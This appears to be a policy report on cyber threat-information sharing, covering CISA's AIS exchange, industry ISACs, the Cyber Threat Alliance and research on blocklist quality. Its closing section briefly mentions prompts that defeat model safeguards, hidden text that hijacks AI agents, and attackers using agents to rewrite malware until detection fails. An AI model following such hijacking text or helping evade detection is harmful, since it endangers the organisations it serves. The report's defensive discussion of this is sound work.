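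DHS OIG published its latest audit on September 26, 2025, four days before the 2015 Act first expired. During the review, CISA officials couldn't produce a plan for running AIS after the Act's expiration. They later supplied an outline, but the agency's leaders hadn't approved it. The officials said that if the Act expired, companies would probably share less, and CISA would have to decide whether AIS was still worth its cost of about $1 million a month.

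That is roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 direct participants in 2024. It might be a bargain if AIS prevents even a few serious break-ins, but CISA doesn't measure whether it does, and its systems don't record whether anyone uses an indicator after receiving it. At the end of 2023, CISA stopped sharing classified indicators with companies, a related service, because it decided the results didn't justify the cost of the technology and staff.

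CISA told the auditors that it had no immediate plans to close AIS and expected to finish weighing its costs and benefits by June 30, 2026. It wants to fold AIS into a broader platform that would also carry commercial threat data. In October 2026, however, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency had set a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities as it rebuilds after staff cuts. If the review includes AIS, CISA may not decide the exchange's long-term future until late 2027. An AI company considering connecting to AIS would have to pay for the work now, without knowing whether the exchange will last or whether the Act will still protect what it shares after December 11.

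## Industry sharing centers and members-only groups

AIS sends one public feed to anyone who joins, and few participants contribute. Most industries have instead set up groups that choose their members, so a company that shares data knows roughly who will read it. Some of these groups also require members to contribute.

### How an ISAC handles a report

Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) are typically nonprofits run by their industries. At the best-known one, the Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC), companies apply to join and pay a fee, according to Sedenberg and Dempsey. Industry also leads most European centers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reviewed these in *Information Sharing and Analysis Centres (ISACs)* (2018) and found that members expect governments to provide a secretariat and expertise but not money.

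MITRE explains that grouping companies by industry often works because they tend to hold similar data, face similar attackers and speak the same business language. But attackers reuse their tools across industries. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told SC Magazine that a method criminals try on banks may later turn up in healthcare, and a hospital that hears only from other hospitals would get no warning.

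FS-ISAC's *FAQs* describe what happens to a report there:

1. The member fills in a form designed for that type of threat.
2. Software adds information about the indicator from other sources, gives it a confidence score and sends an alert to the members. Nobody checks this alert, and its title tells readers that it is automated.
3. An analyst may then study the report, connect it to others and publish a second alert that explains the threat.
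4. Members filter the alerts by category and Traffic Light label, or have their security tools collect them in STIX format.

Members can therefore block a domain within minutes and find out later what the attacker was doing. In AIS, by contrast, most indicators never reach an analyst.

Centers can also hide who sent a report, but this protects a company less in a small industry. If an alert describes fake invoices sent to a maker of hospital beds, and the ISAC has three such members, the other two can easily guess the victim.

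Some groups store shared information in more than one place. CIISI-EU is a sharing group for European financial institutions, and the European Central Bank publishes its rulebook. Each institution runs its own copy of MISP, a free information-sharing program, and connects it to a central copy in Luxembourg. A commercial company supplies further intelligence.

Recipients have to follow the center's membership terms, which limit how far they may pass information on. Ignoring a Traffic Light label is therefore a breach of contract as well as of etiquette. The terms are hard to enforce, because a center with thousands of members will struggle to find out which of them forwarded an email.

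### Seven models and the problem of size

ISACs are one of seven kinds of arrangement that Sedenberg and Dempsey identified from their interviews and public documents.

| Model | Example | What members or users rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Run by government | AIS | Federal law, and labels or classification rules |
| Encouraged by government, run by industry | ISACs | Membership terms |
| Started by companies for their peers | Cyber Threat Alliance | Contracts that require members to contribute |
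| Small groups of vetted individuals | Operations Security Trust | Personal recommendations |
| Open platforms | Spamhaus | Anyone can inspect the data |
| Security products | Antivirus software | The seller's reputation |
| Outsourced security services | A company that monitors its clients' networks | The seller's reputation |

The bed maker probably depends on the last two models even if it never joins a group. Its antivirus company may belong to several groups, and it turns what it learns into updates that the bed maker doesn't have to read. Some antivirus companies also collect data from customers' machines and share it, so a business with no security staff can contribute without doing any work.

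Sedenberg and Dempsey's central finding is that as groups grow, their members share less information, and what they share is less sensitive. A company has to trust that nobody will use its report against it, leak the report to the press or let attackers see it. Recipients have to trust that the report is accurate. In some groups, members also have to trust that others will contribute about as much as they do. This trust comes more easily among people who know one another. One interviewee said that a growing group has "more fingers in the pie", and members may no longer know who sees what they share.

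The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a message. If the bed maker writes to 11 other suppliers, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 1%. If it writes to 7,000 companies, the chance is 99.9%. The bed maker can accept that risk for the attacker's domain name, which it wants as many companies as possible to block, but it would be foolish to send 7,000 companies an account of the warning its staff ignored.

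The interviews support this finding only loosely. Sedenberg and Dempsey didn't measure what groups of different sizes share. The smallest groups also pick their members most carefully, so it's hard to tell whether members are frank because the groups are small or because they already trusted each other.

Small vetted groups admit individuals rather than companies, and members stay when they change jobs. Operations Security Trust admits only people nominated by existing members who already work with them. Groups of this kind may also ask for two or three more recommendations, sometimes from people at different employers. Members can then discuss an attack while it is happening, including which of their own weaknesses the attacker is using.

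Members-only groups are probably the best place to get help during an attack, but they exclude most companies. The bed maker's only technician, for example, probably doesn't know anyone who could nominate them. The groups also work largely in secret, so outsiders can't check how much they achieve. Some of what they learn may still reach other companies, because members often belong to ISACs too and can share general lessons there.

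### Why banks share with competitors

FS-ISAC began less than a year after the 1998 directive, according to *The landscape of European ISACs in 2023* (2024), a survey by the Polish research institute NASK. By October 2017 it had 7,000 members, from large commercial banks to small credit unions. Sedenberg and Dempsey call it the standard example of successful sharing and attribute its early success partly to the fact that many of the banks' security staff in New York already knew one another. FS-ISAC also brought in law enforcement slowly, starting with officials its members had worked with before.

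Banks also have a financial reason to help their rivals. They trade with each other every day, or as one interviewee put it, "they're on the other ends of the trades". If hackers shut down one bank, others may not receive the money it owes them.

This can change the result of the two-firm game, in which each firm lost 4 by sharing data worth 10 to the other. Suppose the data saves the other bank from losing 10, and half of any such loss would spread to the first bank through failed trades. The first bank now loses 4 by sharing but avoids losing 5. It gains even if the other bank never shares anything, so it doesn't need to punish free-riders or care much about the future. The phishing take-down companies had no such tie, since a fake site that imitated a rival's client did them no harm and might even win them a new customer.

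In August 2016, news reports revealed that eight of the largest US banks had formed their own group for sharing and cooperation, one of "a couple dozen" within or associated with FS-ISAC. Sedenberg and Dempsey see this as a possible sign that the center's size was weakening trust. The eight may also have grouped together simply because the biggest banks have the most to lose from each other's failures and have specialists who can use a detailed account of an attack, while a credit union with one technician mainly needs to know what to block. Either way, the eight banks could be franker with one another without leaving the larger center.

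Growth also caused practical problems. In 2016 FS-ISAC sold Soltra, its sharing platform, to a software company because running it had become too much work.

The evidence that FS-ISAC succeeds is mostly its reputation and size. Members pay to belong, so they presumably expect to benefit, though some may join mainly to satisfy a regulator or an insurer. A large membership also doesn't mean that many members contribute, as the early years of AIS showed.

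### Companies that must contribute

The Cyber Threat Alliance deals with free-riding by requiring every member to share. Security companies formed it in 2014 and turned it into a nonprofit in 2017. Palo Alto Networks, a founding member, explains the reasoning in *The Cyber Threat Alliance*. In many groups, large companies supply most of the information because they have the resources to collect it, and they come to resent smaller members who take more than they give.

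In 2017, Daniel told Computerworld that the Alliance gave members 5 points for an indicator it hadn't seen before and another 10 for each piece of context, such as the likely attacker or the industry under attack. Members had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. He expected to refine the formula, so the values may have changed. In his later interview with SC Magazine, he described a graded weekly minimum and said the Alliance could "in theory" expel a company that only took data, which suggests it had rarely needed to.

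The rule strongly favored context, which AIS lacked. A company could meet the 2017 minimum with 2,000 bare domain names a day, or with 286 that each had three pieces of context. But the rule also gave points for new data regardless of accuracy. A harmless address wrongly labeled malicious would usually be new to the Alliance, so a lazy member could earn points with poor data unless someone checked it.

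The rule also keeps out companies like the bed maker. The break-in there produced four indicators in total. With three pieces of context each, they would have earned 140 points, about 1.4% of one day's minimum. Only a company that watches many other companies' networks can meet such a target every week, so the design suits security vendors and perhaps a few very large technology companies.

Palo Alto Networks' *We Can't Do It Alone* (June 2023) put the Alliance's volume at about 11 million indicators and other observations a month, with an average of three pieces of context each. That is far more than the 2017 rule would require. At 35 points per item, a member could meet the minimum with about 2,000 items a week, so 100 members contributing only that much would share fewer than a million a month. Some members must be contributing much more than the minimum, unless many of the 11 million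 are repeats or the minimum has risen sharply. One member, the security company Trinity Cyber, contributes several thousand indicators a week, according to its vice president Jeremy Brown in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (2026).

Members also share research with each other before publishing it, through a program called Early Share. This lets the others protect their customers before attackers learn what investigators know. It only works if no member publishes early, so the Alliance enforces embargoes. In Palo Alto Networks' *The Challenge of Cybersecurity Frenemies and Collaboration* (2025), Daniel says each meeting opens with an antitrust statement. Members may discuss what attackers are doing, but not products, prices or future plans.

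Daniel argues that vendors can share indicators without hurting their business, because almost none of them make their money from selling indicators, and they compete instead on how they use them. Phishing take-down companies are different, because sharing their lists of phishing sites gives away their main product.

The Alliance's most interesting success came from a call among its members, not from shared indicators. In 2017 the WannaCry malware was spreading around the world, and everyone assumed it arrived by email. When Daniel brought the members together, they discovered that none of them had found such an email. They began to look elsewhere, and WannaCry turned out to be a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. A company working alone would have assumed it had missed the email. The format AIS uses would have been little help, because it is built to describe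 what a company has seen. The story is Daniel's own recollection, though, and we don't know how much sooner the call led companies to the answer.

Compulsory sharing can't keep a group active if its sponsor loses interest. Facebook ran ThreatExchange, which also required members to participate and generally admitted only large companies such as Pinterest and Twitter. When Sedenberg and Dempsey looked at the ThreatExchange homepage in October 2017, nobody had updated it for more than a year.

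### A telecom center without the government

On May 19, 2026, eight US communications companies announced a new nonprofit, the Communications Cybersecurity ISAC (C2 ISAC). The companies are AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo, and their security chiefs make up the first board. C2 ISAC planned to start work in June, according to AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026).

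The industry has had a center since 1984, before the idea of an ISAC existed, but it sits inside the federal government, at CISA. Mark Clancy, T-Mobile's chief security officer and a member of the new board, told Cybersecurity Dive that this had made some companies review everything more carefully before sharing it and hold back signs of minor activity that turned out to be part of something bigger. He said companies can be "a little more raw and early" without officials present.

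The need became more obvious after Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage operation that broke into telecom networks. Attacks on these networks often cross from one company to another. Clancy gives the example of SIM boxes, devices that send spam calls and messages. T-Mobile can find a box on its own network, but the server that controls it may be on a competitor's, so neither company can understand the operation alone. Cuts to federal cybersecurity programs gave the companies another reason to do more themselves.

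The 2015 Act was in force when the companies made their decision, and Clancy himself said it gave them enough authority to exchange intelligence with the government. They still wanted to talk without officials present. Legal protection evidently didn't remove their reluctance, perhaps because the Act doesn't cover everything people say in a frank discussion, or because companies don't want a government agency to watch them work out what went wrong.

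The government will still receive some information from the eight companies. They will stay in the older center, which also handles physical hazards, and the new one plans to pass its main findings to federal agencies. Officials will get a more polished account, probably later than before. That may be worthwhile if the companies find more attacks by talking freely, but it could do harm if the government holds classified information that would have explained an early clue. The planners of an ISAC for AI will also have to choose between freer discussion among companies and earlier government access.

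It is too early to tell whether the new center works. Its founders have explained why they wanted it but have not reported any results, and Clancy admits it won't be fully effective until more companies join.

### When a center loses its funding

Sharing centers that depend on government money also risk losing it. The Center for Internet Security runs the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments. In 2025 CISA ended its agreement with the Center and began to offer grants, free tools and direct help instead (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot for state and local governments*). These cuts, the Center warned, would leave state and local governments more exposed to foreign attackers.

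The center's members would struggle to replace the services they lose. In a 2024 survey, 80% of respondents from local governments had fewer than five dedicated security employees. A center that loses a sponsor can charge its members, find other sponsors or cut services. If it charges, the governments with the least security staff may be the first to leave.

In September 2026 the Center started a pilot program with the AI developer OpenAI. State and local governments, among others, will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems and decide which to fix first. This could greatly help a county with one technician. But the program serves a different purpose from the ISAC, because a county can't learn about an attack on the county next door by finding weaknesses in its own network.

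### What official reviews have measured

Official reviews have mostly examined how sharing is organized rather than whether it prevents attacks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has been asking for better organization for more than 20 years. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004) recommended that the Department of Homeland Security develop a plan defining the roles of the department and the ISACs.

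GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) examined 14 federal agencies and seven outside organizations. The agencies used 11 different methods to share threat information with companies, and all 14 said they hadn't fully solved the sharing problems in their sectors. One outside organization said the FBI had briefed it on a threat about five months after it was identified. Nine agencies said companies share too little voluntarily, and CISA said it received very few reports through its own reporting system.

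GAO's main criticism was that the White House's cybersecurity plan had eight initiatives on information sharing but no way to tell whether they worked. GAO wanted "outcome-oriented" measures. The number of alerts an agency sends only measures activity. An outcome measure might be how many companies blocked an attack because of an alert, or how long after the first victim's report the next company had a defense in place.

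GAO recommended that the National Cyber Director, the president's cybersecurity adviser, develop such measures, and that CISA assess whether all 11 methods were worth keeping. GAO still lists both recommendations as open. The director's office disagreed with the first, although in December 2024 it described efforts to add measures to the plan for fiscal 2026. In September 2025 CISA sent GAO notes and agendas from its briefings. GAO replied, in effect, that these records of meetings did not show that the meetings helped.

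European reviews have similar limits. ENISA's 2018 study drew on public documents and interviews that covered 17 EU countries, and checked its findings at a workshop. It gives useful advice on setting up a center, such as agreeing on a code of conduct, securing funding from the start, and having the center evaluate itself periodically. It also asserts that 20 years of US experience prove ISACs effective, but interviews about how centers work can't establish that. ENISA isn't neutral either, since it described itself in a later opinion paper as "motivated to promote the ISAC-model".

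ENISA's *Incentives and Challenges*, an earlier project with the research institute RAND Europe, tried to find out which barriers matter most in daily practice. According to Help Net Security's *Incentives and challenges for cyber security information sharing*, economic incentives mattered more to practitioners than the academic literature had suggested. This fits the take-down companies' refusal to share their phishing lists.

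Most of the public evidence about the Cyber Threat Alliance is praise from its members. Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, marked the Alliance's ninth anniversary by writing that "collaboration works", and Brown's article appeared on the Alliance's own website. Their views carry some weight because their companies give up staff time to take part. But nobody has compared members with similar companies outside the Alliance to see whether members' customers suffer fewer attacks.

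### A survey of a Swiss center

*To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) examined why some members of a sharing center share more than others. It studied MELANI-net, Switzerland's national center, whose closed group had 424 members. They were all senior security managers, from government or from companies that run critical infrastructure, and had passed background checks. Sharing was voluntary. When a member posted a threat on the message board, others could comment, and those who wanted to know more then met in person.

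The center's deputy head invited every member to fill in an anonymous online questionnaire between October and December 2017, and 262 (62%) did. To measure sharing, the researchers asked members to rate how far they agreed with statements such as "I frequently share my experience about information security with MELANI" and to estimate how often they commented on what others had shared, from "never" to "every time". The table gives the results, adjusted for age, education, industry and length of membership.

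| What the member believed | Shared own information more often? | Commented on others' information more often? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing improves security | No clear link | Yes |
| Others will help in return | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing will bring higher pay or job security | Yes | No clear link |
| Sharing takes too much time and effort | Less often | Less often |
| Sharing improves one's reputation | No clear link | No clear link |
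| Colleagues' information is useful | Yes | No clear link |

Only two beliefs were linked to both kinds of sharing: that others would return the help, and that sharing was a lot of work. The link between effort and commenting was the most statistically certain. This agrees with what auditors heard about the work of contributing to AIS. A center that wants more contributions should probably start by making it easier to contribute, for example by letting members phone an analyst who writes the report for them.

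Pay and job security mattered less to members who thought their colleagues' information was useful. Mermoud and colleagues suggest that these members already felt they were getting something in return, so they needed less reward from their employers.

The survey can't prove that any of these beliefs causes people to share, because sharing may also shape the beliefs. A manager who shares often may come to find it easy, and one who never shares may blame a lack of time. The 162 members who didn't reply may well share less than those who did. Respondents also judged their own behavior, and because the questionnaire was anonymous, the researchers couldn't check their answers against what they had posted.

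"Trust" also has a narrow meaning in this study. The researchers dropped a questionnaire statement that colleagues wouldn't take advantage of what a member shared, because the answers didn't fit statistically with those to the other statements about trust. That statement was close to the fear that Sedenberg and Dempsey's interviewees described. The remaining four cover only whether colleagues' knowledge is reliable and useful. All the respondents belonged to the same group, so the study can't show whether members share less as a group grows. To test that, a center could post similar reports to subgroups of different sizes and count how many members respond with something of their own.

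## Whether shared indicators help defenders

A company deciding whether to join a sharing group needs to know if the data it gets will stop attacks. Researchers have tested this by examining the shared lists of indicators. Most lists missed the great majority of attacks, though some shared data clearly helped the people who received it.

The weak results have three possible explanations. Companies may withhold their most useful data, indicators may expire before they reach anyone, or attacks on different targets may have little in common. More disclosure would solve only the withholding, and faster exchange would help with expiry. If attacks differ too much, a company will gain little from other companies' lists, however complete and prompt they are.

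### How to measure a list

Researchers mostly use four measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of real attacks that a list includes. If 1,000 addresses attack the bed maker in a month and its list contains 100 of them, the list covers 10%.
- **Overlap** is the share of entries that two lists have in common.
- **Delay** is the time between the start of an attack and its appearance on the list. Since the start is often unknown, researchers may measure how far one list lags behind another.
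- **False alarms** are cases where the list leads a company to block or investigate something harmless.

In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues applied measures like these to 47 lists of malicious IP addresses and eight lists of file hashes. They collected the lists between December 2017 and July 2018 from public sources, paid services and Facebook's ThreatExchange.

Coverage is the hardest to measure because nobody has a complete record of attacks. The researchers estimated it for scanning, in which attackers probe many computers for weaknesses, by using a "network telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Few people have a legitimate reason to contact an unused address, so a computer that contacts many of them is probably scanning. The telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months. All the scanning lists together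 contained fewer than 2% of these, and around 10% of the more active ones.

The lists also overlapped little. About 73% of the scanning addresses appeared on only one list. For computers that guess passwords, the figure was 88%, and for the other four types of threat it was over 97%. Longer lists weren't consistently faster or more accurate. Data from 2016 showed much the same pattern.

Some entries were wrong. Twenty-one of the 47 address lists included addresses that belonged to popular websites, such as GitHub and Dropbox. A company that automatically blocked everything on these lists could have cut its staff off from their files.

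### How a correct list can block innocent people

Removing such mistakes doesn't eliminate false alarms, because attackers and innocent people often use the same IP address. An office or a mobile network may put hundreds of people behind one address, and one of them may have an infected computer.

*The Abuse Sharing Economy*, by Thomas, Amira and colleagues, measured this problem at Google. They pooled two weeks of abuse reports from six of its services in April 2015, covering 45 million IP addresses. The reports included spam sent to Gmail, fake "likes" on YouTube, bulk registration of fake accounts and failed CAPTCHAs, the tests that ask visitors to prove they are human. The researchers then calculated how much abuse each service could have stopped by blocking addresses that another service had reported.

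The average service could have stopped 14% of its abuse. But 62% of the abusive addresses also carried legitimate traffic, and blocking the addresses on another service's list would have turned away 6% to 16% of the genuine people trying to open an account.

Suppose a website gets 100,000 genuine sign-ups and 10,000 fake ones a day. At these rates, the list would stop 1,400 fake accounts and turn away at least 6,000 real customers. The best list for catching fake accounts, based on CAPTCHA failures, would stop 43% of them, or 4,300, which is still fewer than the number of customers lost. A list could block more customers than fake accounts even if an attacker had used every address on it.

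The result depends heavily on how many visitors are attackers. If the same website is attacked and gets 100,000 fake sign-ups and 10,000 genuine ones, the 14% list stops 14,000 fake accounts and turns away between 600 and 1,600 customers. Blocking could then be worthwhile until the attack ends. The figures for innocent users are also upper limits, because some users counted as innocent were probably attackers Google hadn't caught.

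Thomas and colleagues recommend treating a match as one clue among several. For example, a website could ask a new user from a listed address for a phone number, which would inconvenience genuine customers but keep most of them.

### Data that companies keep to themselves

The phishing study is still the best evidence that withholding does harm. In that study, fake bank sites stayed online far longer when only a competitor knew about them. A comparison of expensive commercial lists suggests that the problem isn't limited to phishing.

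*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading sellers of threat intelligence. Such sellers charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year and forbid customers to share the data. The researchers got access because one of them interned at a company that subscribed to both.

Both sellers claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers. On average, only 4.0% of the domain names they linked to a group appeared on both lists, and the figures for IP addresses and file hashes were lower. When both sellers did list an indicator, one typically listed it more than a month after the other. Sharing would have warned the slower seller's customers about a month earlier, though this finding rests on just 44 indicators.

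Combining the two lists would nearly double the number of indicators each customer received, but it might still leave most of the attackers' domains undiscovered. Suppose the lists are equally long and each is a random sample of all the domains a group uses. An overlap of 4% would mean that each seller had found about 8% of the domains, and together they had found about 15%. The samples probably aren't random. If each seller mainly sees attacks on its own customers, the lists will overlap less than random samples would, and the true shares will be higher than these estimates.

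Low overlap between lists can support opposite conclusions about sharing. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues, 2017) reviews earlier studies with similar results. In one, more than 99% of the entries on 25 blocklists appeared on only one of them. In another, 15 public lists of malicious websites together covered less than 20% of what they were meant to cover. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that sharing is essential because each list contains so much that the others lack. But the extra entries help a company only if the attackers behind them also target it.

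The pandemic gave researchers a rare chance to see what happens when companies set competition aside. In March 2020 a security specialist founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which was open to anyone and published a free blocklist. More than 4,000 people and organizations signed up within three months. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues also joined, and tracked the results for *Helping hands* (2022).

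By July, 738 members had joined the coalition's group for submitting indicators, but only 47 submitted any, and ten of those made 90% of the contributions. Some members may have been free-riding or worried about showing sensitive data to thousands of strangers, and others probably had nothing new to offer.

Only about 5% of the domains that members submitted reached the coalition's blocklist. To avoid false alarms, the coalition automatically accepted a domain only if at least ten of the scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and links, had already flagged it as malicious. The list came mostly from security companies and consisted mainly of ordinary phishing sites. Domains containing "whatsapp" outnumbered those with words related to the pandemic.

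Any sharing group faces a difficult trade-off, because members most need to hear about attacks that nobody else has noticed, but nobody else can confirm those reports. The coalition later let members vote on doubtful domains, but by then most members had lost interest.

### Data that arrives too late

Attackers abandon many IP addresses within a day. In Thomas and colleagues' data, 66% of the abusive addresses were active on only one of 14 days. This is partly because internet providers often give customers new addresses, but attackers also abandon fixed addresses. Outside spam and malware hosting, they used 72% to 80% of the fixed addresses for only one day.

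The lists are often too slow to keep up. On most of the scanning lists that Li and colleagues compared with the telescope, the typical address appeared one to three days after the telescope first recorded it. We can't combine this result exactly with Google's, because Google's data covered kinds of abuse other than scanning, but a list that is two days behind would still miss much of what Google saw.

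The volunteer coalition's blocklist had a similar problem. The researchers visited 250 domains within four hours of their being listed, and 71% were unavailable. Some may only have appeared unavailable to investigators, but many had probably already served their purpose or been taken down.

More disclosure wouldn't help with indicators that go out of date quickly. Companies would have to share them within hours and set them to expire soon afterward, which leaves little time for manual review.

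Some indicators last long enough for a slower exchange to be useful. Among the 1% of addresses that sent the most spam, about half sent it every day of the Google study. These few addresses accounted for 82% of Gmail's spam. Li and colleagues found three malware lists on which more than 40% of the entries matched those from two years earlier. A sharing group could therefore review long-lived indicators carefully and let software handle the rest.

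These measurements are six to 11 years old, but the 2025 study of phishing domains suggests that speed still matters just as much.

### Attacks that have little in common

The Google study is the strongest evidence that attacks on different targets often have little in common, because its design largely rules out the other two explanations. Google had the data from all six services, so no company was withholding anything. The researchers also compared reports from the same day, so few of the addresses had time to expire. Even so, the average service could have stopped only 14% of its abuse.

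Attackers used 6% of the addresses against more than one service on the same day. The United States hosted 41% of the addresses that served malware, while India was the largest source of fake accounts. Even closely related kinds of abuse often came from different addresses. Fake YouTube likes and spam comments both require a Google account, but only 10% to 14% of this abuse came from addresses involved in both.

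The Google study's result may not apply to companies that are more alike. Gmail and YouTube face different crimes, but two banks may face the same gang using the same fake login page, so a study of six banks might have found much more overlap. The Google study also covered only IP addresses, and attackers who change those may still reuse their programs or methods.

Facebook's list of malicious files suggests that some threats are specific to one company. Li and colleagues found that over 99.99% of the list's roughly 944,000 hashes appeared on none of the other seven lists. In a sample of the hashes, only about 12% matched files that at least one security product on VirusTotal considered malicious. The researchers suggest that many of the files were designed to attack Facebook's users, for example through malicious browser extensions. If so, the list was valuable to Facebook but would be nearly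 useless to the bed maker. Some entries may also have been wrong, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

Sending every company the same enormous list of indicators is a poor way to help defenders. It's better to find out which companies face the same attackers. In the DShield experiment, for instance, sharing with a well-matched partner helped a lot, and sharing everything added little.

### Data for people who can act on it

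Shared data works better when it is about the recipient's own computers. StopBadware, a nonprofit that fights malicious software, sends web hosting companies lists of infected pages on their networks. In *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers*, Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016) studied more than 28,000 web addresses that StopBadware shared with 41 organizations between 2010 and 2015.

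The reports led to quick cleanups and made the pages less likely to be infected again. Here the recipient could remove the threat itself, which protected everyone who might visit the page. But pages that had been infected for a long time before the report took much longer to clean afterward. Their owners may have been the least attentive, or the malware may have been harder to remove.

Vasek and colleagues also checked whether the hosting companies got better at dealing with other infections. Thirteen improved, three got worse and 17 showed no clear change. Sharing one list of infected pages evidently doesn't reliably make a company more careful.

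The hosting companies had asked for the data, so they were probably more willing to act than most. The researchers compared them with similar networks in the same country that hadn't received a report, but this can't fully correct for the difference in motivation. An earlier experiment by Vasek and Moore, *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, also found that detailed notices had an immediate effect, which makes it more likely that the reports themselves made a difference.

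The pandemic coalition did best on the new threats it was founded to fight. Other defenders, such as domain registrars and Google through its browser warnings, had acted against 58.4% of all the domains on the coalition's list before they appeared there. For domains with pandemic-related names, the share was 25.1%. The list therefore gave its users a head start on about three-quarters of the pandemic domains.

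However, the pandemic domains made up 2.6% of the list. By these figures, the list gave users a head start on about 900 pandemic domains, compared with more than 18,000 others. Many people also had some protection already, because at least ten security scanners had usually flagged a domain before the coalition listed it.

The list did reach people who had never heard of the coalition. Quad9, a free service that looks up web addresses and refuses to connect users to malicious ones, started using the list in May 2020. Before then, it had at times blocked as few as 30% of the listed domains. Afterward it blocked almost all of them. Its users didn't have to install a blocklist or read a report, although we don't know how many would otherwise have visited the blocked sites.

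### Sharing attack methods instead

Descriptions of attack methods could avoid two of the three problems, because they outlast individual indicators and can apply to targets with no indicators in common. The bed maker's attacker might use a different domain against every victim but still steal an administrator's password and copy files before encrypting them. A supplier that knows this can require a second form of login for administrators, which would help against other attackers too.

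But attackers' methods are harder to turn into reliable alarms. A rule that flags the copying of thousands of files at night will catch the attacker, but probably also the company's backup program, so each recipient has to adapt the rule to its own network.

Bouwman and colleagues' interviews with 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence suggest that companies want more than indicators. Ten mentioned receiving written reports, the same number that mentioned indicators. All 14 valued context that helped them understand or explain a threat. They used intelligence to detect attacks, but also to decide which alerts to investigate first, educate staff and assess possible acquisitions.

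In the interviews, buyers worried much more about false alarms than about missed attacks, because analysts' time is scarce. They therefore preferred short, carefully selected lists to those with the best coverage. One head of security monitoring said a paid source had "negative value" because checking its false alarms took so much time.

Still, readers' satisfaction doesn't prove that reports prevent attacks. Most of the interviewees judged intelligence informally, and one research manager described the process as "just a feeling of the analysts". Reports can also be wrong. One bank asked four intelligence sellers about an attacker it had observed itself. Two gave the right answer, one knew nothing and one was "totally wrong". A mistaken description could mislead defenders for much longer than a mistaken IP address, because defenders expect descriptions to stay valid.

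Other buyers may prefer indicators. Bouwman and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by SANS, a security training organization, in which respondents valued indicators more than information about attack methods. Most respondents worked in security monitoring, where staff can search for an indicator as soon as they receive it.

A sharing center could test the two approaches by giving one randomly chosen group of members the indicators from a recent attack and another a description of the method. It would then hire testers to imitate the attacker against both groups, using new domains and files. The center would record how many attempts each group detected, how many false alarms it had to investigate and how much staff time it used. Indicators would probably do poorly in this test because the testers would have replaced them all, so the center should also run a version in which the testers reuse some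 of the old domains and files.

Even if descriptions of methods won, companies would still have to write them, and lawyers often discourage written accounts of an attack.

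## What AI developers and deployers could share

A bank and a hospital may have few attackers in common, but their AI agents may run on the same model, so hidden text that hijacks the bank's agent may also work on the hospital's. The model's developer can also see some attackers preparing before they reach a victim. AI companies hold evidence that other victims rarely have, though much of it is harder to share than a domain name.

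| Data | Who sees it | Who could act on it | How long it stays useful | Does the 2015 Act cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and infrastructure behind misuse | The developer, and the cloud host that rents out the servers | Other developers, cloud hosts, intended victims | Days for an address, longer for a person's habits | Probably, if the misuse is hacking |
| Prompts that defeat safeguards | The developer, and the deployer if the prompt went through its product | Developers of other models | Until developers block the trick, which may take several attempts | Only if the prompt endangers a computer system |
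| Traces of attacks on agents | The deployer, and partly the developer | Other deployers, the developer, web hosts | Days for a web page, longer for the method | In most cases |
| Records of agents that caused harm or nearly did | Whoever ran the agent, and any victim | Anyone who runs similar agents | Probably as long as similar models are in use | It depends on what the agent did |

Courts don't seem to have applied the Act to data like this yet, so the last column is a best guess from its wording.

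### Accounts and infrastructure behind misuse

A developer can see what an attacker asks its model to do and which account the requests come from, but often can't see whether the attack worked. Anthropic acknowledged in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that it could see only how the attackers used its own model, Claude. The victim sees the break-in but may not know that the attacker used a model. A cloud host may see only a rented server sending a lot of traffic.

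Other developers are the most obvious recipients, because a user banned by one company can open an account with another. But an account used in an attack may belong to a victim, because attackers steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the campaign's traffic with the owners' own. If Anthropic had put those accounts on a shared blocklist, other developers might have cut off innocent companies. The owner of a stolen key needs the warning most, since only the owner or the developer can cancel the key.

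AI may also make ordinary indicators go out of date sooner. One Russian espionage group in the September report used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, to rewrite it until they no longer did. A shared hash of that malware is useful only until the next rewrite. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, evade detections faster than defenders create them.

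The best evidence is often in private conversations, which can reveal far more about a person than an IP address does. In the same report, Anthropic identifies two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as undergraduates and says that one was interviewing for a job at a security company. Such details help investigators, but a mistaken identification could ruin an innocent student's career.

A developer can reduce this risk by describing the behavior and leaving out the conversation. Anthropic did something similar when it studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and wrote a summary of each one. Another developer could use such summaries to look for the same behavior among its own users, but it couldn't check their accuracy without seeing some of the conversations.

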